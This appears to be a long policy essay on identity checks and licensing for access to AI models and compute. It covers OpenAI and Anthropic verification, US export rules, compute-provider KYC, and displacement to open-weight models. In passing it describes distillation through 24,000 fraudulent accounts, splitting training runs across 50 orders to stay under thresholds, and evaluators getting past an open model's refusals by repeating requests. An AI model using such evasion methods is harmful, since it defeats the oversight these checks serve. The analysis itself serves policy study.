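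By late 2026, proof of identity alone gave users less access than it had in the spring. Individuals with Blue access get fewer refusals on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards for these users. To get fewer refusals on the newer models, users need Daybreak Red, which is open only to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, requires a further approval.

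One of OpenAI's criteria is the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A passport doesn't show that ability, so OpenAI has to judge merit, as the Stationers' Company did when it chose new master printers for their skill and good behaviour. Judging merit is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier reluctance to decide who gets to defend themselves.

A failed applicant has little recourse. In August 2026 OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. By November some applicants could try again, but support staff still could not overturn a decision or explain it. OpenAI also removed access from some Blue members while correcting a fault in its verification process. These were probably the users who complained around 19 August, in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that their access had vanished. One had lost it a day after receiving it. OpenAI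 apologised and invited those affected to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

Another member had used the programme since April with a work email address that was not eligible for the new security settings, which OpenAI required in order to protect trusted researchers' accounts. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, this member describes opening a personal account, as OpenAI's support staff had suggested, and passing Persona's identity check. OpenAI still refused access.

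It is hard to know whether the programme has prevented any attacks. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks to stop all misuse, and it also relies on other safeguards. People who fail the check or never apply can still use the standard models, so the check can only limit access to the extra help that Daybreak provides.

### Anthropic's flagged accounts

Anthropic added identity checks to its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026. The change covers only consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The company verifies some organisations separately, asking for a registration number and a representative's identity document.

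Anthropic has given two descriptions of when it checks users' identities. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, a spokesperson describes the check as a way for a "small subset" of users to appeal after Anthropic has flagged their accounts but not banned them. According to Anthropic's help page, it may also check users during routine reviews or when they seek access to certain capabilities. Techzine points out that the policy mentions only "certain circumstances". Users therefore cannot tell in advance what might lead Anthropic to ask for their passport.

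The policy allows Anthropic to collect more than OpenAI's age check does. According to PPC Land, this includes an image of the identity document, its number, the holder's date of birth, a photograph or video of the face, and a template of the face's geometry. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images, but its help page gives no number of days.

People get several attempts at Anthropic's identity check, and those who still fail can contact the company through a form. Banned users can submit an appeal form, and Anthropic's safeguards staff investigate the appeal. This is more generous than Daybreak's procedure, although an appeal is hard to argue without knowing the reason for the ban.

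In October 2026 several holders of Russian passports complained that Anthropic had suspended them after they completed the identity check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), drawing on a report by the Russian news site Meduza, describes a subscriber on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic officially offers Claude. Anthropic suspended the account immediately after the subscriber submitted the passport, and two days after taking a payment. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar suspensions. One shared an unauthenticated message that attributed the suspension to "a large number of signals" of rule-breaking that staff had reviewed.

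Anthropic has not confirmed the cause of the bans, and its published rules do not exclude Russian citizens. Nationality may have been the reason, but other explanations are plausible. If Anthropic mostly checks accounts it has already flagged, it will ban some of them regardless of the owner's nationality. Another version of its help page lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban. That could affect people who signed up in Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and later emigrated. Russians who passed the check also had no reason to write about it online. Figures on bans by the country that issued the identity document would help show whether nationality was the reason.

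Developers had raised a similar question about OpenAI's check on organisations. In the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, one asked whether someone with a Russian document was ineligible even if they lived outside Russia. Both companies could answer such questions by publishing a list of any nationalities they refuse.

### The US government chooses users

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 covered the release of models, not their users. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order required national security agencies to build a secret test of models' hacking abilities, then design a process for developers to ask voluntarily whether an unreleased model fell under the framework.

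Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued a directive under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with finding software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way.

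On paper, the directive restricted who could use the models, and CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that it did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic, which did not verify every user's nationality, cut off all its customers to comply, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). This withdrew the release until 1 July.

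Anthropic published its new identity policy five days after the directive, and Techzine suggested that the company might be preparing to bring the two models back. A spokesperson said the policy was unrelated to the models.

The government came closer to licensing users with OpenAI's next models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release the GPT-5.6 series only to a few organisations that the federal government had vetted. It limited the release under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In 1637 the Star Chamber had similarly named the twenty master printers it would allow. But the restriction on GPT-5.6 was temporary and applied to organisations rather than individual users.

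Critics with different politics concluded that the "voluntary" system was a licensing system in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) based this conclusion on the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agreed, and reported that the administration finalised its framework in early August but declined to publish it. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer called the system "arbitrary" and suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for trying to limit the military use of its models.

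The main argument against this view is that the order of 2 June expressly rejects mandatory licensing, and developers do not have to submit a model. But the government withdrew access to two models and restricted the release of another, so a prudent developer would seek approval even without a legal duty, which for developers amounts to licensing. For most users it was a restriction on release. The directive of 12 June singled out users by nationality, and the restriction on GPT-5.6 singled them out by organisation, but neither created a way for an ordinary person to apply for permission.

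A formal licensing law might have been less arbitrary than this arrangement, because it would normally tell applicants what they had to prove. Since the framework is unpublished, developers outside the process have to infer the standard from what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI. In a statement quoted by the British radio station LBC, Anthropic warned that applying the standard behind the June directive to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

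### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Anthropic had published figures on evasion five months before its identity policy took effect. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They wanted to train their own models on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

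The average was about 670 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000). Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month this would be about 22 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The average hides large differences between the developers:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
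| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Anthropic attributes "hundreds" of accounts to Moonshot. If there were fewer than a thousand, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, at least five times the overall average. These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, and they leave out any accounts it failed to detect.

Anthropic found the campaigns by noticing shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repetitive prompts across many accounts, without relying on passports. It then used technical data attached to the requests to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. Although a single account with 670 exchanges might have looked ordinary, thousands of accounts asking for the same kind of material stood out.

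A strict limit of one account per person would still have made the campaigns harder. The operators would have needed 24,000 people or convincing false identities, and with each ban they would have lost an identity rather than an email address. With only 1,000 identities, they would have had to put 16,000 exchanges through each one, and Anthropic could have capped the number of exchanges per person.

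The check would have been less effective if the operators could have bought identities cheaply. At $20 each, for example, 24,000 identities would have cost $480,000, or three cents per exchange. A company trying to catch up with a leading model might readily pay that. An identity check is therefore a stronger obstacle to someone who needs thousands of accounts for a low-value fraud than to a well-funded competitor.

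Checking passports would not have exposed genuine customers who resold access either, because the names on their accounts would have been real. To find them, Anthropic would still have had to look at how people used the accounts. It responded to the campaigns partly by improving this kind of detection. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most.

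Some of the traffic reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, where Anthropic depends partly on what the cloud company knows about its customers. OpenAI said in April that it was limiting its more permissive cybersecurity models on outside platforms because it may have less information there about who is making a request and why.

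## Identity checks on the buyers of computing power

A cloud company that rents out chips often cannot see what a customer does with them, but it knows how many the customer has rented and for how long, because it bills by the hour. Egan and Heim relied on this fact in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, where they asked the US government to make compute providers identify the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader check on foreign cloud customers, but does not appear to have finalised it. In November 2026 it instead required licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

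### Whom the provider would check

The customer in this scheme is normally a company. The provider would collect its proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors, then identify its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. Each owner would give a date and place of birth, a nationality, a home address and the number of an identity document. The provider would check the answers against official registers and ask what the chips were for. Egan and Heim expect most companies to have this information on hand, because their banks already ask for it. The check would also stop an AI system from renting chips for itself, since it could not show that it was a legal entity.

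The duty would begin at a threshold of total operations, initially the amount needed to train a model like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had used that much in 2023. Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anybody who reached it without passing the check. The training needs of leading models were doubling every six to twelve months, which means growing 8 to 64 times larger over three years. A threshold fixed in 2023 would therefore soon have covered many more developers. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews for these reasons.

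Providers would report to the government only those large customers that fit a high-risk profile. Signs of high risk would include unexplained funding, an order far bigger than leading models require, and a place on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Some of the suggested signs are so broad that a provider might have to report a company because one of its directors was affiliated with a research institute in a "country of concern".

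Organisations on the Entity List could not rent compute above the threshold without a licence, and the government could order a provider to suspend any customer that broke the rules. The scheme would therefore work as registration for most large customers and as licensing for listed ones. Egan and Heim opposed a ban on all Chinese cloud customers, arguing that a provider can switch off rented chips at any time, but nobody can recall exported chips, and that a ban would push China to develop its own.

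### 29,000 chips for 100 days

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, training at that threshold takes 69 million chip-hours. Finishing in a hundred days requires about 29,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent comes to $139 million. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts.

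Egan and Heim point out that a customer placing an order like this has to negotiate with a sales team and reserve scarce chips in advance. The customer will also want the chips in one place, with fast connections between them. The provider wants to be paid, so it already has a reason to find out who the customer is.

Running a finished model takes very little compute. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. With 70 billion parameters, an answer of 1,000 words (about 1,300 tokens) takes 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, which the chip above can perform in less than half a second. The computation used in the training run would produce some 550 billion such answers. A person who rents one chip for an evening to run an open-weight model looks like any other small customer, and a person who runs it at home does not need to rent computing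 power. Checks on compute can thus identify the makers of a powerful model, but they leave its later users to AI companies' account checks.

A business that answers millions of people's questions rents thousands of chips, and its provider may find it hard to tell this use from training. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest judging the use by the type of chips, how they are connected and the hours of use, all of which the provider knows without reading any code.

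### Fifty smaller orders

A developer who wanted to avoid the check could divide the work among 50 customers.

| | One customer | Each of 50 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for 100 days | 29,000 | 580 |
| Operations | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of the threshold | 100% | 2% |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | $139 million | $2.8 million |

None of the 50 would come near the first warning at 50%. Banks call this trick structuring. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money across several days or accounts, and Congress eventually made the splitting itself a crime.

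A training run is harder to split up than a sum of cash, because the chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, and they do this much more slowly between distant buildings than inside one. Researchers have found ways to train with less communication, so this obstacle is weaker than it was in 2023, but a divided run would probably still need more time or more chips.

If all 50 customers used the same provider, its fraud staff might notice shared payment details or similar orders, much as Anthropic did with the accounts that were copying Claude. If each used a different provider, each provider would see only 2% of the work. The providers would have to pool their records to find the rest, and to do that they would first have to identify customers at 2% of the threshold. An order of that size, $2.8 million, might come from a drug company or a university, so a check meant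 for a handful of AI developers would produce files on many ordinary businesses.

Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. It would catch one owner behind several orders, but not if 50 different people had lent their names. The providers would then have to compare dates, chip types and patterns of use, which are commercial secrets. American antitrust law may also restrict such exchanges between competitors. Egan and Heim want the antitrust authorities to publish guidance, and note that the authorities earlier told companies that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns.

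### The proposed rule of January 2024

The Commerce Department's proposal began as a measure against hackers who rent American servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) cites an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. President Biden's 2023 order added the part about AI.

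The Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting servers, storage or networks instead of buying them. Under the rule, the Secretary of Commerce could have exempted some providers, and could have banned or set conditions on customers from certain countries.

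Providers would also have had to report any transaction in which a foreigner might train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the duty depended on the provider's "knowledge", which included awareness of a high probability. A provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately not asking.

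Under Egan and Heim's plan, providers would have checked a few very large customers, including Americans. The proposed rule covered foreign customers, however little computing power they rented, but not Americans. But providers cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information, so the rule would probably have affected Americans too. Egan and Heim had seen an opportunity to combine the two approaches, with a light check for everyone and a thorough one for customers above the threshold.

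i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal had no coherent definition of the services it covered and gave too little guidance on what an adequate identity check was. It also argued that the rule ignored how little some providers know about the final customer, a real difficulty where one company resells another's servers.

The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, shows no later step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalised, although that entry relies on a copy from March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed one of the proposal's two legal bases. The department does not seem to have issued a final version, so the rule appears dormant as of late 2026.

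### A licence for the data centre

Congress meanwhile focused on Chinese companies that rented chips they were not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore legally use an American chip in Malaysia even if it was illegal to ship that chip to Shanghai.

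The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control such access. eeNews Europe reports that the House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) argued for the Senate version, saying that the department had no authority to require a licence for remote use. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank briefing, supports the bill but considers the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow. A second bill, described in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), would merely let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily.

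The department then acted without waiting for the Senate. Its rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The licence covers the supply of chips, so the data centre's customers do not apply for one. Suppliers and data centres must investigate those customers, including whether they have indirect owners in the embargoed countries. The English law of 1799 similarly made sellers of presses and type keep accounts of their sales.

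The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. This is far stricter than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At the rate assumed above, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform that many. The hypothetical developer with 29,000 chips would have 38 times the limit.

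Each of the 50 smaller orders would come to about 9.2 million units, still below the limit if each went to a separate data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, those that share work over a network as a unified whole. Training one model across 50 sites might link them. But a supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, and 50 separate operators might not know that their customers were working together.

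The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already served such customers on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. This exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

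The rule applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The 2024 proposal would have made the provider identify that customer, and the Remote Access Security Act might allow the government to deny that customer access.

### Smuggled chips and borrowed names

The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* includes the headline of another investigation,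 which puts Nvidia's chip sales to China through Megaspeed at more than $7 billion. Neither figure measures proven smuggling, because chips that stayed in Malaysia and served Chinese renters were legal under the old rules, and the criminal investigation is still open.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. Officials could plainly see a buyer of this size, yet in November 2026 the Treasury Secretary still complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict the sales. President Trump suggested that the department may have held back to avoid a quarrel with China. A better identity check would not have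 removed that reason for delay.

Estimates of total smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips performed like the ones in the calculation above and worked together, they could supply almost five training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. None of this would appear in a cloud company's records. Smaller cases reach the courts. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced one involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which it said traders had mislabelled for export.

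Shell companies, which have an owner on paper but little or no business, complicate every version of the check. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily a stranger could obtain one. Posing as consultants, they emailed company-formation firms in more than 180 countries. Almost half the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity document. Firms in well-known tax havens were stricter than those in the United States. The results, published in 2014, are old, but international standards for identifying owners already existed at the time.

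Egan and Heim hoped that a new American register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register, so a cloud provider now has to find out for itself who owns a new company in Delaware.

### What the banks' checks cost and catch

Banks have identified customers and reported suspicious transactions for decades, so their experience is the best available test of the idea. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. The figures come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells compliance services. American institutions file more than four million suspicious activity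 reports a year, so they spend somewhat under $10,000 per report, although the money also pays for other duties.

Anti-money-laundering rules seem to achieve little when judged by the money recovered. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered criminal money, and probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, concluded in 2020 that the rules affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance cost over a hundred times as much as the authorities recovered. Both estimates depend on a guess at how much criminal money exists, because nobody can observe the total directly.

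Defenders of the checks answer that recovering money is only part of the purpose. Banks' reports also help detectives find suspects, accomplices and assets in other investigations. In a US Government Accountability Office survey of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, about 72% said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This is evidence that investigators find the reports useful, but it doesn't show how many cases would have failed without them. Defenders also argue that the checks deter some criminals and make laundering more expensive for the rest. That is plausible but hard to measure, because deterred crimes leave no record.

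The banks' history also supports Egan and Heim's warning about enforcement. American regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led banks to file far more reports and more customers to try to evade them.

The comparison with banks is a weaker objection to a high compute threshold than to a low one. Banks examine millions of people to find a few criminals, while Egan and Heim's scheme would begin with a handful of companies. If a thorough check cost $100,000, that would be less than 0.1% of a $139 million order, and a provider could afford to have experienced staff study each customer. The same check would be 3.6% of the rent for one of the 50 smaller orders, and the provider would have to repeat it for every business that rents a few hundred chips. The provider would then probably rely on automatic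 scoring and cautious reporting, as banks do.

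## How much use moves outside the register

People shut out by a register can often get the same thing elsewhere, as Polish readers did from underground printers. After American states required age checks on pornographic websites, adults still spent about nine-tenths as much time on such sites as before. AI users who dislike a check can turn to open-weight models, which keep improving. In December 2026 the best of these was about three months behind the best closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private.

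### A formula with four numbers

Let s be the share of harmful use that passes through registered services, and b the share of that use which the check blocks. Let d be the share of blocked users who move elsewhere, and q the quality of the substitute, where 1 means as useful as the original. Harm then falls by:

s × b × (1 − d × q)

Suppose that 80% of harmful use goes through registered services and the check blocks half of it, or 40% of all harmful use. If 60% of the blocked users move to a substitute that is 70% as useful, 42% of the blocked harm comes back. Total harm then falls by 0.4 × 0.58, or about 23%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured all four for an AI service.

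The table changes one number at a time and leaves the other three alone.

| Number changed | Fall in harm at its best value | Fall in harm at its worst value |
|---|---|---|
| s (0.8) | 29% | 0% |
| b (0.5) | 46% | 0% |
| d (0.6) | 40% | 12% |
| q (0.7) | 40% | 16% |

In this example b matters most, because a perfect check would double the fall. But a company can't easily raise b, since a passport doesn't show what its holder intends, and a stricter check may drive more people away, which would raise d. When d and q are both high, they matter more than b. If d × q were 0.8, cutting either d or q by 10% would increase the fall by 40%, whereas raising s or b by 10% always increases it by 10%.

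Counting the people who move can also understate d. Suppose ten of a hundred blocked users are skilled criminals who cause half the harm. If all ten move, and half of the other ninety do, 55% of the users have moved, but they account for 75% of the harm.

### Where the visitors to Pornhub went

The best evidence on how much use moves outside the register comes from American laws requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and more than twenty states followed. Pornhub, the largest site, introduced a check in Louisiana but blocked visitors from nearly all the other states with such laws. XVideos, a Czech competitor, ignored the laws, much as foreign websites stayed outside South Korea's real-name law.

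Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google searches to study how people responded to age-verification laws. They used data from states without such laws to estimate what people in the affected states would otherwise have searched for. Over three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than estimated, searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs, services that make a user seem to be in another place, were 23.6% higher. The team had published its method in advance. They also tried other reasonable methods in their 2025 preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, and got consistent results across 3,200 estimates.

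Google scales each search term against its own peak, so the rise for XVideos cannot be subtracted from the fall for Pornhub. The data don't show searchers' ages, although the laws were meant to protect minors. Someone who searches for a VPN may never install one, and Google may record a VPN user as being in another state. Ford, of the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, found that VPN searches stayed high for about 20 weeks, while searches for free alternatives showed no sign of declining. People who already have a VPN don't need to search for it again, so the decline after 20 weeks doesn't mean they stopped using it.

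Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided most of these problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people, whose location the researchers knew even when they used a VPN. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the leading adult sites before the restrictions:

- 50 hours stayed on sites that had never complied.
- 30 hours continued on the restricted sites through a VPN.
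- 10 hours moved to sites that did not comply.
- 10 hours stopped.

In the formula, s is therefore 0.5. If the restrictions blocked everyone who didn't get round them, b is 1. Of the 50 hours affected, 40 continued by another route, so d is 0.8. With equally good substitutes (q = 1), use falls by 0.5 × 1 × 0.2, or 10%. The answer has to match because the inputs come from the same data, but the calculation shows where the laws lost their effect. Half the use was never subject to a check, and three-quarters of the displaced hours went back to the same sites.

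The panel contained only adults, most of them on desktop computers, and it did not capture private browsing. Brown and colleagues argue that the behaviour of 18- to 24-year-olds gives some idea of what teenagers would do. Their d is based on time spent, so it does not measure harm.

Britain has required age checks since 25 July 2025. That autumn, Pornhub's owner, Aylo, reported that its British visitors had fallen by 77%. In TechRadar's *The age verification effect*, an Aylo executive says that traffic to some sites without checks has "grown exponentially", though Aylo has a commercial interest in seeing the law enforced against them. The regulator, Ofcom, counted about 650,000 daily users of VPN apps before the checks, more than 1.4 million in mid-August and about 900,000 in November, so roughly a third of the increase lasted. These figures are too rough to give a value for d, because a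 Pornhub visitor who switches on a VPN is no longer counted as British, and people also use VPNs for other purposes.

Few adult sites try to stop visitors from using VPNs to avoid age checks. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult sites subject to European age checks. One appeared to detect and block VPNs, and two checked visitors' ages regardless of their apparent location.

A VPN defeats a check that applies only in certain places, but it would not defeat OpenAI's check on organisations, which applies wherever the customer is. A blocked AI customer needs a rival service, an open-weight model or somebody else's identity, all of which take more trouble than a VPN. This suggests a lower d for casual users, though a criminal who expects to make money from an attack will take more trouble than someone looking for a video.

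### SIM cards in other people's names

Most governments require identification to buy a SIM card. The evidence that this reduces crime is poor. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, reported in 2016 that it knew of no study showing a reduction, though it has a reason to be sceptical because its members pay for the checks.

Mexico introduced compulsory SIM card registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after a review concluded that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it was aimed at. The review attributed this to the policy's assumption that criminals would use SIM cards registered to themselves or their accomplices. Extortion calls rose by 40% and kidnappings by 8% between 2009 and 2010, but violence was growing for other reasons, so these increases don't prove that registration failed.

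The Philippines made SIM registration compulsory in 2022, and the following year investigators told the Senate that they had registered a card with a photograph of a monkey. Criminals who can do this do not need to leave the registered service. In the formula, this weakness is a low b rather than a high d, and better open-weight models would not change it.

### How far behind the open models are

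For AI, q depends largely on open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, to find when a closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

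Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Gaps in hacking ability are more relevant to the security case for licensing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report on its successor, GLM-5.3, in *The Epoch Brief*.

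| What the test covers | Open model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | Raschka |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 6 | Raschka |
| General ability | Average of the best open models in 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI |
| A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 | AISI |
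| Hacking ability, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Mantell and Stewart |

In 2025, open models were six to ten months behind on AISI's hacking tests, so the gap there has narrowed. Public tests may overstate how good open models are, because the models' developers can prepare for the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

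How much a lag in months lowers q depends on the task. A fraudster who wants fluent scam emails loses nothing by using last year's model. With q at 1 and d at 0.8, as on the adult sites, the fall in harm shrinks from 23% in the original example to 8%. Open models are much further behind on the hardest attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes joint British and American tests in which K3.1 Pro's predecessor could not complete the most difficult exploits. If q were 0.2 for such work and the other numbers stayed as in the original example, harm would fall by 35%.

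For a criminal, q can even exceed 1, because a weaker model that complies can be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking in those tests without refusing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused, but AISI got past its refusals by repeating the request.

### What it takes to run one

The best open models are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone need 18 chips. Three servers with eight chips each would leave some room for the text the model is processing. A model with 30 billion parameters needs only about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card, but it is much less capable.

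Renting 24 chips at $2 an hour each costs $48 an hour, which is a serious expense for a teenager but a trivial one for a criminal gang. Twenty-four chips is also less than a thousandth of the 29,000-chip order that a compute check might catch. Most people would not rent chips, because hosting companies sell answers from open models by the word. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the older closed models that these two roughly matched. A government could make hosting companies check identities too, but there are many of them, in many countries, and anyone can start another with the same model files.

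### Removing the hacking lessons

Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises it used to improve the model, but kept general programming. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released version solved 81%.

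This measure needs no register, because it affects every copy of the model, whoever downloads it. In the formula, it reduces q. If q were about a tenth lower, harm in the original example would fall by 25% instead of 23%. The measure also weakens the model for people who had never used a registered service, whom account checks cannot reach. Teaching a model what it never learned is probably harder than undoing its training to refuse, though a determined group could still train it on hacking material.

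The cut was small compared with the model's improvement. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the same tasks, so attackers who switched to the filtered version still gained a much better tool. They could also choose DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. The filter also affects defenders. In AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

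### What a few months are worth

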